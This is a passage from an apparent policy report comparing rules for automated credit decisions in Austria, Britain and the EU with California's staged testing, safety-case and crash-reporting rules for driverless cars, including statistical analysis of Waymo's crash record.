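In the Austrian case, the authority also examined whether the companies were allowed to automate the decision. In October 2023, a broker applied for an electricity and gas contract on a man's behalf. The supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, sent a welcome message, then cancelled the contract within about a minute because of his credit rating. Its system had retrieved a score of 403 from the credit agency KSV1870. Higher scores mean greater risk, and the system apparently refused anyone with 400 or more.

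The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), treated both the score and the refusal as solely automated decisions but found only the refusal lawful. The automation was necessary for entering into a contract, it reasoned, because the supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. Checking them by hand at 30 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 couldn't use that exception because it had no contract with the man and no prospect of one. Since he hadn't consented and no law authorised the score, the agency had acted unlawfully. The authority also found that neither company had properly informed him about the automated decision, and ordered both to give him an explanation that an average person could understand.

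The order forbids KSV1870 to calculate scores from this man's data for automated decisions without his consent, but it does not stop the agency from scoring other people. noyb (2025), the campaign group that represented him, said that the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

The authority's reading of "necessary" is generous to large companies. The supplier needed some way to check creditworthiness, but the case for automating the check rested on the cost of staff. Any company with enough customers could make that argument, so the exception would be easiest to use for systems that affect the most people. The outcome is also awkward, because the supplier may automate its refusals but the agency may not supply the scores they depend on without each applicant's consent. Companies will probably add a consent box to the form. If people can't get a contract without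 ticking it, they have little real choice.

### Britain's move to permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own law when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

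A British lender that bases its refusals on payment history no longer has to show that the automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by consent. It still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must also tell applicants about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data. A company may use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and a contract or the law requires or permits the decision.

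The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so much depends on how companies interpret those words. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the British data protection regulator, cites a Bank of England survey in which only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI were fully autonomous. But firms' own descriptions may not be reliable. When the regulator looked at recruitment, many employers said their tools supported human decisions, but often nobody was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. Candidates in those cases would not be told about safeguards they were entitled to.

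Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. This power could settle uncertainty quickly, but it also lets a government narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

Supporters emphasise flexibility and lower costs. The law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* calls the more flexible regime one of the Act's most transformative changes. The government expected businesses to save about £4.7 million a year on legal advice. That is about £107 for each of the 44,000 businesses that the ICO estimates use automated decisions, slightly less than the £111 the ICO expects each organisation to spend on reading its new guidance. Because the saving in legal fees is so small, the economic case has to rest on companies automating more decisions.

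Critics object to the loss of the general restriction. In *Briefing*, delli Santi (2025) of the Open Rights Group told MPs that the bill removed important protections and that they should instead extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions. The recruitment findings give this proposal some support, because it would stop employers from avoiding the safeguards by pointing to a person who merely clicked "confirm".

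The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), was open for comment from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Regulations that took effect on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added product rules to the rights people already had under the GDPR. It classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the AI is used to detect fraud. A company that makes a high-risk credit system must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but can generally assess its own compliance without an outside body.

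The maker must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A lender that uses it must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. Those staff need to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and be able to override a result or stop the system.

A lender could satisfy this duty by having trained staff monitor the system and intervene when necessary, without a human reviewing every loan. The Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it in most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but has no equivalent rule for credit. Article 22 would still apply to each automated refusal.

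These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Applicants may benefit sooner from the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, with rules set to apply from 20 November 2026. It entitles them to human review on request whenever a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if a person also took part.

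### What review on request can change

One argument for these rights is that a calculation should not settle people's prospects if nobody will discuss it with them. The Austrian authority, drawing on a legal commentary, said Article 22 aims to prevent people from becoming mere objects of computer programs. A low error rate does not remove this concern, because even an applicant whom the model judged correctly may deserve a hearing, and a hearing has little value if the person conducting it only reads out the score.

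The practical argument for review on request is that applicants know things the lender doesn't, for example that a debt belongs to somebody else with the same name. Review on request also takes less staff time than checking every decision in advance. If one in 50 of the Austrian supplier's 6,000 monthly applicants asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the work would take 60 hours a month instead of 3,000.

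In the same case, the review came too late. After the man complained, KSV1870 manually rechecked his score and lowered it to 337, well below the supplier's apparent cut-off. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, this cut his predicted risk of default within a year from 3.53% to 1.98%. But the new score arrived five months after the refusal. The supplier had offered him a different, more expensive tariff after 12 weeks, by which time he had signed a worse contract with a competitor. The authority nevertheless found that the supplier had respected his right to a review. A company can therefore comply with the right without repairing the harm, though this case doesn't show how reviews usually turn out, because a campaign group chose to pursue it.

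A review can correct wrong data and take account of new facts, but it may not correct every refusal that turns out to be unnecessary. Even if the original 3.53% figure was accurate, more than 96 in 100 people with the same score would have paid without a default, and a reviewer with the same information couldn't tell which ones. Human judgement may not be more generous either, since Freddie Mac's underwriters would have rejected far more borrowers than its software did.

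Critics say that people rarely ask for a review, or that it seldom changes anything. They may be right, but neither Article 22 nor its British replacement requires companies to publish the figures that would help test this: how many people they refuse automatically, how many ask for a review and how many succeed. The ICO acknowledges that there is no reliable count even of the people affected.

Letting people ask for a review is likely to have only a limited effect on total errors. The invented American lender with a cut-off of 580 refused 250 people, 202 of whom would have repaid. Suppose 5% of those refused, or 12 or 13 people, asked for a review. Even if all of them would have repaid and the reviewer approved every one, about 94% of the mistaken refusals would remain.

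Reviews could still help a lender find its mistakes. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, the lender can later see whether someone its model rejected repays. People who ask for a review aren't a random sample of those refused, so the lender can't work out the model's overall error rate from their repayments. But if most of those approved after review repay, the lender has a reason to approve some other refused applicants at random and find out how many more it has misjudged.

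## Staged road testing and safety cases for driverless cars

California makes companies gather evidence on the road before they can sell driverless rides, because a later review can reverse an automated loan refusal but not a crash.

California's first testing rules, in 2014, required a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over at once. In February 2018, the state adopted rules for cars with nobody in that seat, which relied heavily on the manufacturer's own judgement. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), a company had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe to deploy. The company also needed a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and a plan telling the police how to deal with the car. The rules set no minimum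 number of test miles.

The DMV issues three permits: one for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without, and one for deployment, which means commercial use. During testing, a company may carry members of the public only if nobody pays. To carry passengers or charge fares, a robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates limousine and ride-hailing companies. In August 2023, the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Two months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Covington points out that the DMV rewrote its rules in 2026 without changing the commission's.

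### The rules of April 2026

The new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, set a minimum mileage for each step. They also allow driverless trucks in California, where the old rules excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the main thresholds, and Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the lower thresholds for vehicles that can't exceed 25 mph.

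| Test miles required | Low-speed | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver, before deployment | 10,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Before a major change to a permit | 10,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

At each of the two testing stages, a truck maker may drive up to 400,000 of the required 500,000 miles in other states, provided it gives California the same reports on those miles. It therefore needs a million test miles before deployment, at least 200,000 of them in California.

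Besides the mileage, a company's application must describe its safety case and report the crashes, hard braking and breakdowns from the previous year. The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the vehicles don't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The previous test was whether the vehicles were safe to operate. The new wording is more realistic, because no car is perfectly safe, but Covington notes that the rules never define an unreasonable risk. This gives the DMV wide discretion, and a company can't know in advance how good its results have to be.

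Seven kinds of change need new permission, according to the testing half of the regulation, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*:

1. a different level of automation
2. a different type of road
3. a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher
4. a new geographic area
5. lifting a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
6. a new make or model of vehicle
7. different days or hours of operation

The list covers the permitted conditions thoroughly but leaves out software updates. A company must apply to the DMV to drive on Sundays, but it can replace the software that recognises pedestrians without applying, as long as the car stays within its permit. The FDA, by contrast, required a protocol for software changes to IDx-DR. California asks for the software version in a testing application, but California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes this as a marker in time for later incident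 reviews. Driving software changes often, and requiring 25,000 new miles for every update would delay safety fixes. Still, the miles in an application may be weak evidence about the version on the road a year later.

Deployment permits don't expire, so the DMV relies on what it learns after issuing them. Companies must report regularly on crashes, mileage and stranded vehicles. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can now also impose limited restrictions, for example on fleet size, operating areas or weather conditions. Previously, its main option was to suspend the whole permit.

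### What 50,000 miles can show

If a company's test cars drive 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their injury rate at 3/50,000, or 60 per million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for all American traffic in 2013, or 0.77 per million. The test is therefore compatible with an injury rate 78 times that of human drivers.

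| Miles without an injury | Upper bound, injuries per million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 | 78 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 39 |
| 500,000 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 3,900,000 | 0.77 | 1 |

The comparison is rough. One crash can injure several people, so the human rate of injury crashes is lower than 0.77 per million miles and the real gap is wider. Unreported injuries narrow the gap, and trucks differ from ordinary traffic. These problems don't change the conclusion for a light vehicle, because a car with ten times the human injury rate would still have about a 68% chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone.

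Even the second row overstates how much the testing shows about the software. A light vehicle completes 100,000 miles before deployment, but for the first 50,000 it has a safety driver who may prevent crashes that the test is supposed to reveal, so those miles measure the software and the driver together.

Deaths are much rarer, so their rate takes far longer to measure. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2024, a company would need 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the human level. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which they calculated would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. A single death along the way would raise the requirement at the 2024 rate to about 395 million miles.

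A record with no deaths is the best case, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, if the true rate were the same as for human drivers. The test would have to run until there had been (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which nobody would allow. It would also take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Brad Ideas' *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* disputes the conclusion some readers drew from such figures, that nobody can test a driverless car before release. It argues that RAND claimed only that road testing is not enough, and that a car ten times as safe as a human driver would need fewer miles to prove it. The arithmetic supports the second point. In 275 million miles, a car ten times as safe would be expected to cause 0.3 deaths, which gives it a 74% chance of causing none, compared with 9%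 for a car only 20% safer. Mileage can therefore confirm a very large improvement much sooner than a modest one, although 275 million miles is still more than a company could drive before launch.

It takes fewer miles to show that driverless cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers than to show that they cause fewer deaths. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability, which is right for deaths. But human drivers would cause about eight reported injuries over that distance, and a fleet that caused only two would have an upper bound of 0.63 injuries per million miles, below the human rate. Companies had driven much less than that at the time. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 and been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That record is compatible with a true rate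 anywhere between 0.2 and 5.6 injury crashes per million miles, so the cars could have been far safer or far more dangerous than human drivers.

A threshold of 50,000 miles helps find frequent faults. If a car blocks a junction once every 5,000 miles, the company should see it happen about ten times. The miles must cover the whole operational design domain, so a company can't do them all on one quiet road. Rare combinations of conditions will still get little testing. If 2% of the miles are at night in the rain, the car is tested in those conditions for only 1,000 miles.

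The mileage threshold guarantees that the DMV has some test driving to review. The rules don't require those miles to be free of crashes, so the department has to judge whether any crashes and breakdowns are acceptable.

### Building a safety case

Because mileage can't rule out rare crashes, a company needs to argue why they should be rare. In California, this argument, called a safety case, must show that the company's engineering has kept the risk from being unreasonable. It must cover five areas, the first of which is functional safety, or harm from parts that break. The second is safety of the intended function, which covers harm from an inadequate design even when everything works as designed, such as when a working camera can't make out a dark coat. The others are cybersecurity, the particular risks of machine learning, and daily operations such as maintenance. The DMV also took 14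 topics from an industry group's recommendations and listed them in the rules, from the car's intended use to how the company investigates crashes.

Here is one branch of an invented safety case, for a car that drives on city streets at up to 35 mph. The main claim is that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk there. One claim beneath it is that the car avoids hitting pedestrians who cross unlit streets at night, and that claim rests on four others:

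1. The car detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at least 40 metres away.
2. It can stop within 40 metres, even on a wet road.
3. Where something could hide a pedestrian until the last moment, the car has already slowed down.
4. If a sensor fails or gets dirty, the car notices and slows or stops.

The second claim is partly arithmetic. At 35 mph, the car covers 15.65 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react, it travels about 8 metres before braking. With a wet-road deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 15.65²/(2 × 4), or about 31 metres, to stop. The total is just under 40 metres.

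The company then tests the first two claims on a track. It sends a dummy in dark clothing across the wet track 300 times, and each time the car detects it in time and stops. This puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for similar dummies on similar tracks.

Simulation covers many more situations than a track can. The company varies the pedestrian's speed, the angle, the street and the parked cars in 50,000 simulated crossings. Most of the collisions occur when someone steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. At 35 mph the car can't stop in that distance, so the company makes it slow to 20 mph beside parked vehicles at night, which cuts the wet stopping distance to about 14.5 metres. The simulation could be wrong about how well the sensors work in the dark, so the company recreates the track tests in the simulator and checks that the detection distances match.

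Road tests check whether real pedestrians resemble the dummies and simulated pedestrians. Suppose the cars pass 2,000 pedestrians at night with a safety driver on board, and the logs show that one car did not detect a man under a black umbrella until he was 25 metres away. No one was hurt, and a crash count would not include the incident. But the first claim is now false as written, so the company has to improve the detection, lower the speed or stop driving on unlit streets.

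Unlike plain mileage, this method lets a company study a rare danger without waiting for it to occur. Suppose that once in 100,000 miles a pedestrian steps out at night so close that only prompt braking prevents a collision, and that the car hits the pedestrian in at most one such case in 100. The car would then have at most one collision of this kind per 10 million miles. To establish the same rate by driving alone, the company would need to drive 30 million miles without one.

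The result is only as reliable as the numbers that go into it. A test of 50,000 miles can't establish how often a once-in-100,000-mile event occurs, so the company would need other data, perhaps from human driving. The argument may also omit something important. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The invented branch has the same gap, because none of its four claims is that the car can predict the pedestrian's path.

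A good reviewer would find that gap, so catching it depends largely on how closely the DMV reads the safety case. In 2025, the department said it would evaluate whether a safety case was complete when a company applied and refer back to it after incidents. The final rules add a "substantive review" of testing applications and allow the department to consult outside experts. But companies submit only a description of the evidence, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The department also chose not to prescribe a single standard because, it said, no overarching one exists for automated driving. That is reasonable while the technology is changing, but it makes companies' safety cases hard to compare.

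### Why California stopped counting interventions

Before 2026, companies had to report every disengagement, meaning any time the automated driving was switched off during testing, including when the safety driver took over. Journalists and companies often ranked the results by miles per disengagement. The DMV has dropped the requirement because these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

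The count of interventions mixed serious failures with routine precautions. A safety driver might take over because the car was about to hit a cyclist, or because a fire engine was a block away and company policy called for caution. The rate also depended on the route. A company with one intervention in 10,000 miles on wide suburban roads could easily have worse software than one with 20 in the same distance downtown. A company could also improve its rate by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

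Some interventions are nevertheless very informative. Fortune reported in 2016 that safety drivers had prevented 13 accidents that Google's cars would have caused. Google attributed all of its accidents to humans, so counting only accidents would have made the software look faultless. However, it is difficult to separate those 13 interventions from the rest.

The new rules are meant to do this by limiting the monthly reports to cases in which a safety driver took over because a system failure kept the car from driving reliably. Companies must report such a failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, industry groups had asked for the narrower measure because the old one produced many reports with no bearing on safety. The new measure should produce fewer irrelevant reports,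 but it leaves companies more room for interpretation. The definition refers to a "malfunction", and a company could argue that software which misjudged a cyclist's path with high confidence had not malfunctioned. The DMV can ask for sensor data on any failure a company reports, but that doesn't help with failures the company leaves out.

### When the car cannot continue

Software that can't read a retinal photograph refers the patient, but a moving car that can't continue has to stop first. California requires a driverless car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might do this because a sensor has failed or because heavy fog is outside the conditions it is permitted to drive in. The company must also explain how the car will come to a controlled stop if the system is too badly damaged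 to carry out the normal procedure.

Stopping isn't always safe. The deployment half of the California DMV's regulation, also titled *Order to Adopt*, calls for the car to move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable". As driverless cars became more common in 2021 and 2022, the DMV received reports of them stopped in the road. Companies could often get a car moving again remotely, but sometimes they had to send someone to retrieve it. They didn't have to report these events to the DMV. The 2026 rules introduce monthly reports on every driverless test car that stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it.

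Remote staff do one of two jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal and leaves the driving to the software. If a delivery van is blocking a narrow street, the assistant might confirm that the car may cross the centre line to pass it, and the software then determines when and how to do so.

Remote driving is riskier than remote assistance because it depends on the connection. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at 25 mph travels more than two metres before it receives the command to brake. A remote driver must therefore have a permit from the DMV, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. Both the driver and the assistant must be able to immobilise the car, and the safety case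 must state the average and maximum delays between the car and its remote assistants.

Most requests for remote assistance come from the car, so assistants handle escalated cases rather than review every decision. This works when the software detects its own uncertainty. If it mistakes a person for a shadow, the error would not trigger a request. The rules set no fixed number of assistants per car, but companies must explain how they decide how many to have available. That number is hardest to get right for events such as a citywide power cut, when hundreds of cars may need help at once.

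Emergency crews must also be able to reach the company, under provisions that took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. For light driverless vehicles, the company must run a dedicated telephone line and answer calls within 30 seconds. Crews at the car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through a voice link in the vehicle. Whoever answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, have it moved or let the crew move it.

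Officials can also close an area to driverless cars, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or stay away, but the rules set no deadline for the cars to be gone. A company could therefore comply even if one of its cars, stuck behind fire hoses, was still in the way half an hour later.

### Other routes to approval

The federal government demands less than California does. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not how well software drives. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and other standard equipment can therefore go on sale without any federal review of its driving. NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it doesn't comment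 on them, and Covington describes most as high-level narratives.

A company that wants to leave out required equipment needs an exemption. In 2020, NHTSA gave one to Nuro, whose small delivery vehicle had no room for a driver and so did not need mirrors. The exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles over two years and required Nuro to report on how they performed. Such exemptions give the agency a chance to ask about the driving software, but only because the vehicle's unusual body makes an exemption necessary.

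The federal role also makes California's rules less secure. Some of them, such as the requirement for an interior light that indicates automated driving, may conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design. In May 2026, Covington reported that state and federal politicians had promised to overturn the rules and that the Teamsters union in California had vowed to go to court.

Germany has had a national law for driverless vehicles since July 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the relevant state's authorities approve the area where it will operate. The law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but who doesn't have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle can't go on and gets no answer from the supervisor, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The supervisor's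 role is close to remote assistance in California, except that Germany requires every vehicle to have a supervisor assigned to it.

Many countries outside the United States rely on type approval under UN agreements, in which one country's authority tests a type of vehicle and others accept the result. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, was the first to cover a system that takes over the driving. It originally applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads, and the person in the driver's seat had to take back control when asked. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. A UN text prepared for a vote in June 2026 covers automated driving more broadly than this single function. It combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in use.

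Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to defining how safe a driverless car must be. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025, the government said it planned to pilot driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

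That is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes. If removing those crashes cut the death rate by 41%, it would fall to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, ignoring the small share of miles that drunk drivers account for. A company would then need some 470 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that its cars matched that rate. The higher standard therefore makes ministers rely even more on evidence other than mileage.

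## Crash data and failures after driverless service began

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage and crash counts on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, over 5,000 times the driverless mileage California requires before a light vehicle can go into service. That is enough to measure how often the cars are in crashes that injure people, which no company can do before launch. But some of the most serious failures since 2018 came from faults that would barely change an average crash rate.

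### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes. The current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), cover crashes on public roads if the automated driving was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software gave up control at the last moment.

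A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. It reports less serious crashes monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car struck something. News stories and lawsuits count as notice, even if the company hasn't verified them.

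Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial damage. They also had only one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA dropped many of the minor reports because they seldom helped its investigations. Losing those reports matters little, but the longer deadline means the agency may hear about a dangerous fault four days later than before, while the whole fleet still has it. Companies can still report sooner, as Waymo did when one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later.

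A bigger weakness is that the order covers only crashes. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody, the company doesn't have to report it.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, and without the mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. The California DMV now collects mileage, and the state's 2014 rules already required reports of any test collision that caused injury or damage.

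The companies write the crash descriptions themselves. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical one with the street names removed. In it, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped in October 2026 for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street. The truck's trailer then hit the car, and the passenger went to hospital with minor injuries. A researcher who has only this description can't check whether the car could have stopped somewhere safer.

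Written descriptions can also leave out important facts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the federal reports and compared its answers with the boxes that companies had ticked on the forms. The descriptions omitted the injury in at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, and the airbag deployment in at least 20 of 112 crashes with one. The ticked boxes can mislead too. Automated cars needed towing far more often than the vehicles they collided with, partly because a robotaxi with a damaged sensor can't drive itself away.

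### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

The most detailed independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or involved manual driving, and two that lacked a usable description. This left 736 crashes.

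Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with human crashes, which are usually counted only if someone calls the police. The researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They counted "maybe" as yes, which biases the comparison against the automated cars. Of the 159 crashes that remained, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

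Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

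Waymo's own comparison covers more miles and adjusts the human figures for unreported crashes and location. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so about 100 happen for every 68 on record. Correcting for this raises the human injury rate by 47%. Crashes are also more common on dense city streets, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much Waymo cars drive there.

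The table shows Waymo's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate, so 1 means no difference and 0.25 means a quarter as many crashes. The intervals in the last column come from applying a standard method for rare events to Waymo's published counts and treating the human rate as exact. The two studies define some crash types slightly differently.

| Crash type | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
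|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| At an intersection or from the side | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) |
| Front to rear | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) | 0.52 (0.42–0.64) |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) | 0.18 (0.09–0.31) |
| Only one vehicle | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) | 0.03 (0.00–0.10) |
| Pedestrian | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| Cyclist | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |
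| Motorcyclist | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 0.19 (0.08–0.37) |

The IIHS figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each based on one to three Waymo crashes, so they show very little by themselves. Waymo's larger sample is much more informative. In that sample, Waymo cars were in nine injury crashes with cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 65.

Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in Waymo's data, largely because other drivers cause most of them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Waymo's cars could contribute to these crashes by braking abruptly and surprising the driver behind. Jang checked for this by comparing how often the struck vehicle was already stopped and found no pattern that suggested it, though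 this can't rule out sudden braking in individual cases.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate for the area is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Location probably explains much of the rest, because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo hardly drove. Waymo's adjustment makes sense, and the company publishes the data behind it.

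A comparison that leaves out both adjustments is deliberately harsh on Waymo. Waymo's injury rate across all its cities was 0.67 per million miles, while the IIHS rate for human drivers, counting only police-reported crashes, was 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though it includes injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover different years and Waymo's also includes Atlanta, but it would take a much larger error than these differences introduce to bring Waymo's rate up to the human one.

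Empty cars explain part of the lower injury rate. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, while a car with a human driver always has at least one person who can get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes injure someone. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% less common, and airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too.

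### Insurance claims and deaths

Liability claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on police reports or on a researcher's reading of a crash description. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers from the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against recent cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison is useful because some of Waymo's advantage over the average driver could come from having newer cars.

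Waymo had only two injury claims, compared with about 26 predicted by the benchmark, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Injury claims can also take years to settle. One advantage of liability claims over crash counts is that they focus on crashes that someone blames on the insured vehicle. Since Waymo helped write the study, the IIHS work remains the better source of independent evidence.

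Waymo's record on serious injuries is already strong. Its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes. At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by June 2026, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider. The software does not appear to have caused either death, but both crashes belong in the comparison because the human rate also includes drivers who did nothing wrong.

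If those were the only two fatal crashes, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of doing so well. That suggests a real benefit but falls short of the usual 5% standard, and one more fatal crash would make the evidence much weaker. Waymo also says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

### Tesla, Zoox and other companies

These results don't apply to other companies' cars. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in the IIHS sample, 10 of them possibly serious enough for a police report, but without its mileage, they can't tell whether 10 is high or low for the distance its cars drove.

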